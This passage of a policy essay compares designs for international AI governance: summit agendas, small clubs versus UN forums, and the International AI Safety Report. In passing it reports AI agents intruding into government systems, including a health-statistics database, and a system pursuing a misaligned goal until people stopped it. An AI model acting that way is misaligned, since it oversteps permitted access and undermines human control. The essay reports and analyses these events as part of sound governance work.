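The second deliverable was the Trusted AI Commons, the collection of testing tools named in the declaration. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia backed the idea, but nobody committed enough money to develop new tools. In June 2026, four months after the summit, Ravindran said that his colleagues had begun to gather material and would announce the site soon. He expected it to start as a repository for other people's work. The OECD, a group of mostly rich economies that already maintains similar tools, had agreed to direct its users to the site.

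Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing AI Assurance and Civil Society Engagement Following India's AI Impact Summit* makes a different criticism, that the group focused on narrow technical tools when countries also need laws and institutions that can act on the results. This is fair, though a repository with no development budget was unlikely to produce even the tools.

Ravindran rejects the charge that the Delhi summit neglected safety. He estimated in an interview that more than 60% of its events dealt with access, safety, cross-border collaboration and related matters. Carnegie India's summary omits access and applies the figure to "safety, trust, and cross-border collaboration". Ravindran also counts job losses as a safety issue, because he does not think AI is ready to work without people.

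The EU's accounting problem also arises at summits, where the rules are looser. Suppose a summit has 100 sessions, of which 10 are on safety, 35 on access and 15 on cross-border collaboration. By Ravindran's method, 60 of them count. If the organisers gave full weight to the safety sessions and the EU's 40% weight to the other 50, the total would be 30. An evaluator interested in catastrophic risk would start from the 10 safety sessions and might exclude several of those. A track called "Safe and Trusted AI" can include almost any topic, so its existence is weak evidence of how much work goes into preventing a catastrophe.

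Meanwhile, many of the specialists met outside the main programme. Alanoca and Okolo observe that such gatherings, including AI Safety Connect, have become more formal meeting places for people who work on AI safety and ethics. These meetings protect discussion of those subjects, but they also create the isolation that mainstreaming is supposed to end.

### The case for breadth

Supporters of a wide agenda usually argue that it is fairer. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), from an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, calls AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South. Without the means to build or govern AI, these countries risk depending on foreign systems, including some trained on these countries' own national data. On this view, a few large economies have no right to settle the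 rules among themselves. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty* (2026) likewise credits the Delhi summit with challenging the narrow agendas of earlier summits.

Ravindran also thinks it is a mistake to open the discussion with what he called a "0.0001 percent existential risk" in a country where AI could improve basic health care and schooling for hundreds of millions of people. He gave no basis for that number, and many researchers would put the risk far higher, but his point about priorities does not depend on it. A health minister with too few doctors will judge a safety proposal partly by whether it delays something that could save lives this year.

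A stronger argument is that narrow safety work is less effective at improving safety. Researchers from Asia, Africa and Latin America made this case in Delhi on 20 February 2026, when they launched what its founders call the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, listed in the programme as the Global South AI Safety Research Network. The founding members include Digital Futures Lab in India, Ravindran's centre in Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa and ITS Rio in Brazil. Urvashi Aneja, who directs Digital Futures Lab, argued that organisations close to where people use AI can find dangers that laboratory tests miss.

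Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) cites an example from Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation. In some local languages, the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water", so a medical chatbot could miss an emergency. Developers test most models mainly in English. The same gap in testing could matter for catastrophic risk, since a safeguard that stops a dangerous request in English does not help if the model answers the same request in another language.

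The researchers also object to who has taken part in safety discussions. Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Center on AI Governance, told Transformer that mainstream discussions of safety had not adequately included the expertise or realities of the Global South. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, called the new network "timely but also late" and pointed out that Kenya was the only Global South country in the international network of safety institutes.

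A broad agenda may also bring leverage over developers. Amir Banifatemi, who leads responsible AI at the technology company Cognizant, said at the launch that companies face no penalty for being unsafe. Governments that cannot build frontier models still buy AI systems, and one of the network's first five projects is to write guidelines for public purchasing. If large markets such as India, Brazil and Nigeria refused to buy models that had failed certain tests, developers would have a commercial reason to pass them. A forum that interests only the countries with frontier developers cannot apply that pressure.

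These arguments convincingly support drawing on more people and places for safety work, but they give less support to letting catastrophic risk compete with every other subject under one heading. The network's other four projects concern multilingual benchmarks, harm to women, evaluation methods with a focus on labour markets, and health information systems. All are worth doing, but none is mainly about weapons or loss of control. The network is also preparing a Global South AI Safety Report, due before the 2027 summit in Switzerland (Digital Futures Lab, *Issue #32*, 2026). It will cover harms specific to local contexts and the gaps in existing safety frameworks. The report seems likely to complement Bengio's but would be a poor substitute for it.

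A broad agenda can still protect a place for catastrophic risk. At the Seoul summit, leaders issued a broad declaration and ministers issued a separate, much more specific statement. Ravindran indirectly supports the same division. Asked about neglected risks, he chose emotional dependence on AI and said there were enough people to study every kind of risk, so nobody needed to wait until existential risk had been dealt with. If he is right, a host can cover both existential risk and other risks without taking time from either. Lucia Velasco of the Oxford Martin School has proposed two separate tracks, one of them for the leading AI countries and companies.

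A core group limited to rich countries would repeat the exclusion that Adams and Thigo describe. It would be better to restrict the group's topic to catastrophic risk but keep its membership open to other countries. An Indian specialist in testing models across languages could then take part, and would probably notice things that a group from London and San Francisco would miss.

### When each choice is better

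A separate safety track makes more sense where the leadership changes often and nobody has the power to inspect what the other tracks do. It also suits work that needs scarce specialists, because seven working groups cannot each recruit an expert on pathogens. A title alone is not enough, as the Paris track showed. The track needs its own money, a remit narrow enough to keep other subjects out, and time in the main programme that a host cannot cancel on its own. It should also have a right to a response, such as a rule that ministers must reply to its findings within 60 days, because a protected track may still be ignored.

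Mainstreaming is the better choice when most of the danger comes from decisions that other departments make. For example, if a national government's ministries are about to connect AI agents to hospitals, the power grid and the tax system, a safety unit with no say over those projects would achieve little. But mainstreaming needs a central office that can send bad work back, a definition of safety work that departments cannot stretch, and an outside auditor. The African Development Bank lacked effective accountability, and its mainstreaming policy was not carried through in practice. The EU had an auditor and still overstated its climate spending, so an institution with neither effective accountability nor an auditor should expect worse.

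The AI summits meet none of these conditions for mainstreaming. They have no central office or auditor, and each host decides what "safe" covers. Until that changes, a protected core is the safer choice for catastrophic risk, preferably with a mandate and funding that do not come from the host. Summit texts can also give catastrophic risk its own section, as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does with its safety and security chapter.

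A larger institution with permanent staff can combine a separate safety track with integration, as the UN did for gender equality. Of ten officials who work on catastrophic risk, eight might stay in the core group while two read the other tracks' drafts and ask for changes. The core group should come first, because two reviewers without specialists to support them would soon have little to contribute, while the core group can still do useful work in a year when everyone else ignores it.

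## Choosing between a small club and a universal forum

Who belongs to a protected core group largely determines what it will discuss. A small club admits only a few states or companies, chosen for their capability or shared interest, while a universal forum, such as the UN General Assembly, is open to every state.

### Why membership shapes the agenda

Few countries can build frontier AI. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, according to figures from the UN's scientific panel cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). If each of the UN's 193 members has an equal vote, the two countries with about 90% of this computing power have about 1% of the votes.

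Most of the governments invited to Paris and Delhi worried more about access to AI than about catastrophe. Governments showed the same priorities before the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in July 2026, in a six-month consultation that received more than 1,500 written submissions. *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Capacity-building means acquiring the skills, computers and institutions needed to use and govern AI. Most of the other groups, which included companies, academics and civil society, ranked safety first.

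The result does not show that most groups put catastrophic risk first, because the respondents chose to take part and "safety" can refer to a faulty medical chatbot as easily as to a biological weapon. The governments' answer matters more here, since governments decide what a UN forum does.

A club can put safety first by leaving out most of the governments that have other priorities, but this makes it less legitimate. The World Economic Forum, quoted in AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance*, counted 118 countries that belonged to no significant international initiative on AI governance.

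### The two-track proposal

A week before the Paris summit, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* proposed combining the two forms by dividing the summit into two tracks with different members and agendas. Lucia Velasco wrote the memo with 29 co-authors, including Bengio and researchers from Google DeepMind and several Chinese institutes, though the memo says that authorship does not imply agreement with every recommendation.

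Track 1 would cover the governance of advanced AI, defined as systems at least as capable as the most powerful of the day. Countries could qualify through their AI capabilities, legal authority over a leading developer, expert talent or regulation, and members would review these criteria periodically. The likely members were the EU and 15 countries: Australia, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. The leading AI companies would also take part, possibly as observers. Track 2 would bring in many more countries to discuss how AI could serve the public.

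A committee of Track 1 members would maintain a multi-year plan and set that track's agenda, while the host would control Track 2's. Track 1 members would choose hosts from among themselves two years ahead, and a small core staff would stay on from one summit to the next. Any political declaration would focus on Track 1. Under these rules, France would have inherited Seoul's unfinished work on thresholds and would have had to explain to the committee why the programme omitted it.

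The two tracks would share a summit, and Track 1 members could propose countries for Track 2. The proposal also includes regular contact with the UN, such as coordinating meeting dates and exchanging information. Most of this influence runs outwards from Track 1, so a designer should also give Track 2 countries a way to influence Track 1. If a Track 2 country found that a model gave dangerous help in Swahili, for example, that country should be able to put the finding on the Track 1 agenda.

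The paper anticipates several objections. Outsiders might see Track 1 as elitist, and countries might not agree on fair criteria for joining it. Separating advanced AI from the rest of AI governance could be artificial. Too many rules could discourage heads of government, who have put effort into these summits partly because they could shape them. The charge of elitism has some force, since the list of likely members includes no country from Africa or Latin America.

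A more serious weakness of the proposal as a safeguard is that the committee would include France and India, whose summits widened the agenda, and the United States, which rejects global governance of AI. Such a committee might have approved much of the Paris programme. Hosts would also keep final authority over their summit's output, so they could still drop a threshold from the closing text. A stricter rule would require the committee's consent before a host could remove unfinished work.

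Velasco had made the case for a specialised summit in *The AI Summit Series*, an earlier essay for the Centre for the Governance of AI. Velasco argued that leaders cannot attend every meeting on AI, so they will skip one that offers nothing distinctive. Velasco also thought that the company commitments made in Seoul could not have come from a forum centred on states, such as the G7 or G20.

### The G7 and the Hiroshima process

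The G7 looks like a promising club for work on catastrophic risk. It has seven rich members, all of which signed the Bletchley Declaration, and the EU takes part in its meetings. Its leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process under Japan's presidency in May 2023 and published a code of conduct that October. Under the code, developers of advanced AI should check for dangers such as models that can help with biological or nuclear weapons or copy themselves.

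That took a little over five months, and it shows that a club of states can address companies directly. But Velasco is partly right, because the Chinese and Middle Eastern developers that signed the Seoul commitments have little reason to follow a code written by the G7.

The Hiroshima code is voluntary, and developers can report on how they apply it through a framework run by the OECD. In February 2026, OECD secretary-general Mathias Cormann named coordinated transparency and incident reporting as the most critical infrastructure to build for frontier safety, and gave the code as an example, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. The reporting framework was updated that May.

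A month later, the G7 leaders met in Évian, France, and adopted nine declarations. Tanner and colleagues point out that none of the leaders' texts mentioned the Hiroshima process. Child safety was prominent instead. The leaders called for AI systems suited to the user's age, safety by design and joint measures against AI-generated sexual abuse material. Their other discussions of AI centred on supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. They also had a working lunch with the people best placed to answer questions about frontier models, executives from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

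This diluted attention to catastrophic risk. Officials continued the technical work on the reporting framework, but they no longer had visible backing from the leaders, who could have turned parts of it into obligations. Leaders can agree on a joint text about protecting children more easily, because the harm is already visible and hardly any voter opposes such protection. Even in a club of seven, catastrophic risk has to compete with subjects like this, and the presidency passes to another country every year.

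### The Nuclear Security Summits

A club with a narrower subject did better for a while. In April 2010, US President Barack Obama invited 46 other countries to Washington to discuss how to keep terrorists from obtaining the highly enriched uranium or plutonium needed for a nuclear bomb. Leaders met again in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016. The summits largely left aside disarmament and other nuclear disputes that would have divided the participants.

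Governments were expected to arrive with specific pledges. Ukraine promised in 2010 to give up its highly enriched uranium and shipped out the last of it in March 2012, days before the Seoul meeting. From 2012, groups of countries also made joint pledges, known as gift baskets. These did not need everyone's agreement, so 35 countries were able to promise at The Hague to reflect international guidance on nuclear security in their national rules, even though Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not join at the time.

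Russia then stayed away from the 2016 summit. Its relations with the United States had collapsed after it annexed Crimea, and it objected to the privileged role of the summit's organisers. Obama was in his last year in office, and no later president revived the series. Officials from some of the countries formed a contact group to continue the work, but leaders no longer had a summit deadline to meet.

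Some of the results outlasted the summits. The uranium removed from Ukraine did not return. In 2005, governments had agreed on an amendment to strengthen the main treaty on protecting nuclear material, but two thirds of the treaty's parties had to ratify it before it could take effect. Leaders at the summits pressed governments to ratify it, and it took effect in May 2016, five weeks after the last summit. Some countries would have ratified it anyway, so the summits were only partly responsible.

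The comparison with AI has limits. A country finishes the job when it ships out its last uranium, but AI developers keep releasing new models that need testing. Many countries at the nuclear summits also had material to secure, so they could make useful pledges. Few governments have a frontier developer to regulate, so fewer could make comparable pledges at a large AI summit.

### The UN Global Dialogue

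The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue by consensus in August 2025. Delegations from 163 countries attended its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. That is almost six times as many countries as at Bletchley. More than 3,000 people took part, including over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, gives higher figures of 4,200 people and nearly 170 states.

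The United Nations made safe, secure and trustworthy AI one of four themes, but the same theme also covered whether different countries' rules can work together. It put human oversight under another theme, human rights. Catastrophic risk could come up under several of the four themes, but none was dedicated to it.

The EU's speech shows how frontier AI could get lost as a subject even when a speaker raised it. Roberto Viola, a senior European Commission official, began by discussing the value of the Dialogue and the need for an independent scientific baseline. He then described the startling pace of frontier AI, but moved straight on to medicine, data centres and competitiveness. The risks he listed in the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) were harm to children, attacks on power grids, energy and water use, financial instability, and lost income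 for artists and journalists. He returned to frontier AI near the end, with a sentence on cross-border information-sharing and preparedness.

Other governments had different priorities. The working-level US delegation emphasised adoption and growth. An analysis of the participants' statements by academics on EJIL: Talk! found very little about where countries could work to keep AI from threatening peace or security. It described universal access to AI as the one recurring theme that could produce commitments.

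The two Co-Chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces their four areas of "emerging convergence":

- AI can help development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions need sustained investment.
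- Governments and developers must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, so cooperation is necessary.

None of the four mentions frontier models, weapons or loss of control, and they refer to "risks" only in general terms. The Dialogue had no earlier record on catastrophic risk, so its agenda was not diluted, but the omission does show how little universal agreement existed on the subject. In January, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, had proposed a common framework for testing frontier models as the first part of a global roadmap.

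Rebecca Finlay, who heads Partnership on AI, and Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, led the safety theme and wanted more than the summary's points of convergence. In their article *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), they argued that new systems should be released only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. They also asked the UN to build a common baseline from existing texts, including the Seoul commitments and the Hiroshima code. Their article followed a week of public warnings from company heads, so it is weak evidence of what the governments in Geneva would have accepted in July.

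On 23 September, France used its presidency of the 15-member UN Security Council to hold a ministerial briefing on frontier AI risk. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio warned ministers about catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control.

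France had also hosted the Paris summit and the G7 in Évian, where catastrophic risk was a much smaller part of the agenda. Its choice of subject in September may reflect the Council's security mandate as well as that summer's incidents. But another member holding the presidency could have chosen a different subject.

### Clubs with other priorities

A small club is not necessarily interested in safety. In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on supply chains for computer chips, AI and rare earths. Ten new partners joined at its second summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. The United States and 34 other countries signed the summit's statement in favour of AI-led growth. Washington then offered between $1 million and $50 million for each of three projects, starting with a system to speed up shipments through Panama's ports.

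Many of the countries in Pax Silica want assurance that they will keep access to American frontier models, according to participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues. The US government had delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, which showed them that access could depend on a decision in Washington. A group organised around access could make safety tests a condition of it, but Pax Silica has not done so.

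China has its own club, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it in Shanghai a year later. Chinese officials present it as a way to help countries build their own AI and narrow an "intelligence gap" with the leading countries. Participants in the same discussion noted that no Western country and few African ones had joined, and said the organization was more about appearances than clear commitments.

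A forum based in Washington and Brussels gave that verdict within days of the signing, so it may be premature. China's plan for AI cooperation does include security governance as one of eight areas. But development is the organisation's main attraction for new members, as it was for many governments in Geneva. The two leading AI powers have each set up a club, and neither club focuses mainly on catastrophic risk.

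### Weighing legitimacy, speed and durability

The universal forum has the better claim to legitimacy, because countries that build no frontier models can still be harmed by them. On the day of the Security Council briefing, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. A club that writes AI rules without any of these countries will have trouble persuading them to adopt those rules.

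Small clubs usually act faster than universal forums. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, governments agreed to create the Global Dialogue, which first met nearly two years later. The G7 produced its code of conduct in a quarter of that time. A universal forum also gives each country a reason to hold out for its own concern. Joris de Mooij, in the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), describes the resulting difficulty of moving "beyond the lowest common denominator".

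Neither a small club nor a universal forum guarantees that the great powers will cooperate. China is not in the G7. The United States and China both belong to the UN, but at the Security Council the American representative, Michael Kratsios, warned against any drift towards global governance. The most promising agreements may be between these two countries alone. In May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. Such a protocol would address one form of misuse but not models that escape their developers' control.

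The International Atomic Energy Agency is a precedent for moving from rivalry to a wider institution. In 1953, the United States and the Soviet Union held most nuclear capability, and international inspection looked politically impossible. PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026) argues that the agency began work four years later because both sides came to prefer some visibility into each other's activities. Today neither the United States nor China seems eager to open its AI laboratories to international inspectors.

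A forum can last longer than its attention to a particular subject. The G7 has met since the 1970s, but its leaders stopped mentioning the Hiroshima process within three years. The UN Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York. The Dialogue's new Co-Chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must first seek agreement on priority areas for AI governance, as the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains. If catastrophic risk is not among them, the forum could continue for decades without doing much about it.

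A small club keeps catastrophic risk on its agenda only while its leading members want it there. Voting rules can help when a single host is unsympathetic, for example by letting any three members keep an item on the agenda. But they cannot make a great power attend, as Russia showed when it skipped the 2016 Nuclear Security Summit.

The best use of a small club is to create rules that can outlast it. Suppose 16 members agree that developers must test whether each new frontier model can help users with biological weapons, and must report serious incidents within 15 days. The members could write both requirements into national law within two years and offer the same text to every country through the UN. Those laws would remain in force even if the club broke up in its third year.

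Countries without frontier developers should help to write that text, and some will need money to take part. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora propose a UN trust fund for this, and a club could pay for participation in the same way. The members should start on the laws while the leading powers are still interested, since the nuclear summits lasted only six years.

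## A dedicated scientific report: the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, the scientific survey that governments backed at Bletchley, covers the risks of general-purpose AI and ways to reduce them. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025, two short updates that autumn, and the second full edition in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio has chaired it from the start. The summits changed their theme twice in the same period, so the report's history shows how well a document can stay focused on risk while the meetings it was written for move to other topics.

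### What each part of the design protects

Most of the report's design comes from a short set of rules, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). Later hosts never had to decide whether to commission a report, because the Bletchley governments had already agreed to one. A host can leave a subject off a summit programme without explaining why, but cancelling a report that thirty governments have sent experts to work on would attract attention. However, the rules covered only the first report, in two versions, and required the secretariat to explore options for anything after 2024.

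The report covers only general-purpose AI. The interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), left out systems built for a single task, which can cause harm through biased hiring or bad medical advice, and left autonomous weapons to other forums. This excluded a large part of the debate on AI policy. But the limit applies to technologies and doesn't restrict which of their harms the report can consider. A chatbot can replace workers, use a lot of electricity and reproduce copyrighted text, so the report could cover jobs, the environment and copyright.

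The chair has the final say on scope, writers and wording, so government nominees can argue with Bengio but cannot outvote him. This authority is probably the strongest protection in the design, but it depends heavily on who holds the post. In Mahoney and Thelen's scheme, this much discretion allows conversion. A chair with other interests could keep the title, the staff and the panel but produce a report on productivity. The UK chose Bengio when it hosted the first summit, and the rules do not say how to choose a new chair.

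Bengio appoints the writers, who have full discretion over the content. The rules require the secretariat to publish the writers' names. For the interim version, Bengio accepted no input from companies, to avoid conflicts of interest. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and others reviewed drafts of the first full edition, and OpenAI joined the reviewers for the second. Developers can point out mistakes about their models, but the writers decide which comments to accept and do not have to soften their claims.

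Each government that attended Bletchley could nominate one expert to an advisory panel, which comments on drafts and meets at least twice for each report. If members still disagree, Bengio decides as chair, and members who object can have their objections printed. In the UN's climate panel, by contrast, governments approve the summary of each report line by line. If every government had to approve the text of the AI report, a nominee who wanted to remove the section on biological weapons could hold up all of it. Instead, Bengio can keep the section and put the objection in a footnote or an appendix. But because governments have not committed themselves to the findings, they can ignore them more easily.

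The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations. This helps keep governments with opposing policies on the same panel, since a minister can accept that a model might help someone make a pathogen without accepting that developers should need a licence. It also means that the report contains nothing for governments to comply with.

The secretariat is split between the UK's testing institute and Mila, the Quebec AI institute where Bengio works, so the French and Indian organisers had no control over its staff. The contributor lists, a rough measure of resources, name ten people in the secretariat for the January 2025 edition and fourteen for the February 2026 edition. Some may work part time, but there is no sign that the secretariat shrank while safety was losing its place at the summits.

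The short updates, which were added later, help keep the report from going out of date. Work on the first full edition ended on 5 December 2024. Before it was published at the end of January, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, that were much better than those of earlier models. In a note at the front of the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) warned readers that AI had become more capable since the experts wrote their risk assessments. One of o3's results was a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that he had recently thought out of reach.

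By October, Bengio had concluded that a yearly report was too slow. He wrote in the first update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, 2025), that important changes could happen within months or even weeks. In an accompanying article, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, he and the second edition's lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, promised timely evidence at the same standard as the full report.

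### How the scope changed

The table compares the three main versions. The share of pages is calculated from the contents pages and covers the sections on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, which are the main routes to catastrophe in the Bletchley Declaration. For the interim report, the share includes the section on "dual use science", the nearest equivalent to the later weapons section.

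| Version | Experts | Risks with their own section | Share of risk pages on the three routes to catastrophe | Countries with a nominee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interim, May 2024 | 75 | 13 | 27% | 30 |
| First edition, January 2025 | 96 | 13 | 30% | 30 |
| Second edition, February 2026 | over 100 | 8 | 43% | 29 |

The report covered broad topics from the beginning. Six of the thirteen risks in the interim report were "systemic": the labour market, the global AI divide (the unequal spread of AI's benefits around the world), market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright. The interim report also had a section on bias. At the end, Bengio promised more on the environment and said he would like more on the AI divide.

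In the first full edition, the section on the environment grew from at most two pages to eleven, one more than loss of control. The section on the divide, now about research and development, grew from one page to four. Loss of control had also grown, from three pages to ten, and the share of pages on the three routes to catastrophe rose slightly. The report had added broad topics without taking space from the original ones. It also added a section on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

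The two updates of late 2025 were narrower. The first covered new capabilities and their implications for biological risks, cybersecurity and human oversight. The second, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025), covered technical safeguards and risk management.

The second full edition narrowed the main report as well. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) restricted it to "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped the sections on bias, the environment, privacy, copyright, the research divide and market concentration. They kept the section on the labour market and added one on human autonomy, which covers excessive trust in AI output and some lonely users' dependence on companion apps.

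The change followed a long consultation. Bengio's reasons were that careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is greatest, and that a narrower report would complement broader work such as that of the UN's new scientific panel. The panel has since taken up much of what the International AI Safety Report dropped. Its preliminary report in July 2026 covered seven domains, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

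This is the clearest case so far of a safeguard narrowing its focus while the summits broadened theirs. The summit hosts had been adding subjects for two years when Bengio removed six from the report. He could do so because the rules left the decision to him. If it had belonged to a committee of thirty governments, they would have had to agree to drop the environment and the research divide, which some of them care about more than loss of control.

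However, "emerging" is a poor substitute for "catastrophic" because it selects risks that are new or uncertain, whether or not they are severe. Scams, blackmail and companion apps all qualify, and these and other broader risks still fill more than half of the risk pages. The labour market probably stayed in the report because its future depends on what the next models can do, but so does their energy use. A designer who wants to protect coverage of catastrophic risk should write severity into the definition, for example by limiting a report to harms that could kill thousands of people or leave humans unable to regain control of a system. Otherwise the next chair can readmit almost any risk by calling it new.

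### Paris, Delhi and the American withdrawal

Ministers from every host country have written forewords to the report. The British and South Korean ministers each wrote one for the interim version, the French and British ministers wrote one together for the first edition, and the British and Indian ministers each wrote one for the second. Hosts that widened the agenda were evidently happy to be associated with a report on safety, but their summits then made little use of it.

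In January 2025 Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, and Peter Kyle, the British science secretary, wrote that the report laid the foundation for important discussions in Paris. Within two weeks the organisers had reportedly moved the panel about it to a side event, and the closing statement mentioned neither weapons nor loss of control. Alistair Knott, a computer scientist in New Zealand, wrote in his lecture slides, *2025 AI Safety Report*, that the report was meant to inform the discussion in Paris but "that didn't happen".

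The contrast was sharper in Delhi. In his foreword to the second edition, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw singled out thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments as practical ways to reduce severe failures. Under an if-then commitment, a developer promises to take a particular precaution if its model reaches a particular capability. Less than three weeks later, his government hosted a summit whose declaration included no thresholds or if-then commitments and did not use the word "risk". This happened even though Balaraman Ravindran, who led the summit's group on safe and trusted AI, had been India's nominee to the report's panel for the first two versions.

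The panel's membership held up better, with one large exception. China, Brazil and Ireland did not sign the ministers' statement on severe risks in Seoul, but all three have had nominees on the panel for every version of the report. The United Kingdom and the United States refused to sign the Paris statement, but both had nominees on the panel for the edition published about two weeks earlier. Membership is easy to keep because it commits a government to little. Panel members give technical feedback and, as Bengio and colleagues point out, do not endorse any policy.

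The United States is the exception. Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce was its nominee for the first two versions, but the February 2026 list omits the country. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists 29 nations with a nominee, and no other country had left. The November 2025 update still listed 30, so the decision probably came late. Bengio confirmed that the American government had commented on drafts and then declined to back the final version. The government gave no public reason, and it was leaving other international bodies at the time, so its departure may have had little to do with the report's content.

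The report came out on schedule despite losing American backing, as its rules were designed to ensure. It kept its American expertise, with researchers from Stanford, Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Princeton among the writers. The loss of US government support still matters, because most of the leading developers are American and that government is best placed to act on the evidence. The United States is now the only original member that does not support the report.

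There is more evidence of people praising the report than of anyone relying on it. The Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), a web page last updated in June 2026, summarises the findings and names Australia's panel member. China Daily covered the second edition favourably and highlighted its references to China's AI safety framework and to voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese companies. This suggests that both governments see some value in being part of the project, but it does not show that either changed a decision because of the report.

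### Money, updates and a third edition

The UK government agreed to provide the secretariat only until the participating countries found a suitable long-term international home, and named Bengio as chair for 2025 (UK government, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025). According to a government press release, talks at the UN, in the network of safety institutes and elsewhere would inform the choice of home. A year later, the UK had commissioned the second edition too, and the secretariat was still in its AI Security Institute (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026).

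The report doesn't depend on the summit host, but it does depend on the United Kingdom, whose ministers could end most of its operational support in an ordinary budget round without consulting the other 28 countries. If five governments each paid a fifth of the cost under a four-year agreement, one could leave and 80% of the money would remain, giving the others time to replace the missing share. Moving the report into the UN would also spread the cost, but it might expose the report's scope to the pressures that widened the agenda elsewhere.

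Neither the 2024 rules nor the British promise commits anyone to a third edition, though there are some reasons to expect one. The UK has moved the report to a dedicated website and says that future reports will appear there. Both full editions came out about two weeks before a summit, so a third could come out shortly before the Geneva summit in 2027. But this habit is less secure than a date in a mandate, so the designer of a similar report should schedule at least three editions in advance.

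The events of 2026 have made a new assessment more urgent. The second edition, released in February, draws on evidence published before December 2025. A minister who read only that edition would miss the most important evidence of the year, the Mythos disclosure in April and the July intrusion by OpenAI's agents. Bengio and colleagues judged in that edition that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control and leave people no clear way to regain it. That may still have been true in July, since people did stop the agents.

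That September, the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, published an assessment of the intrusion. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) describes how a real system combined a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. It is useful that a second body could respond, but both projects rely on Bengio to lead them. If he had to choose between them, the narrower report might lose its main defender.

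### Criticism of the authors and of the emphasis

Some doubts about the report concern Bengio, who chooses its writers and is one of the best-known advocates of stronger action on AI risk. In September 2026 he told the Security Council that it faced "an unprecedented threat" and that companies had no convincing technical solutions (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). He was speaking for himself, and the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the chair's views. Still, a government that dislikes the speech could easily use it as an excuse to distrust the report.

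The contributor lists partly address this suspicion. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for his scepticism about predictions of AI catastrophe, has been a senior adviser to every version. His frequent co-author Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers of both full editions. A chair who wanted only agreement would have been unlikely to choose them, but their presence does not show that the balance is right, since the chair has the final say. A future mandate could reduce the suspicion by letting a scientific academy, rather than the chair, appoint a third of the writers.

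A related complaint is that the report gives too much weight to speculative harms. The best-documented version came from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, who used his right to record a differing view in the interim report. He thought the tone was too negative and feared that policymakers would pay less attention if the outlook seemed bleak no matter what they did. He also wanted more on education, democracy and the information people receive, and he called the neglect of human rights assessments a significant omission.

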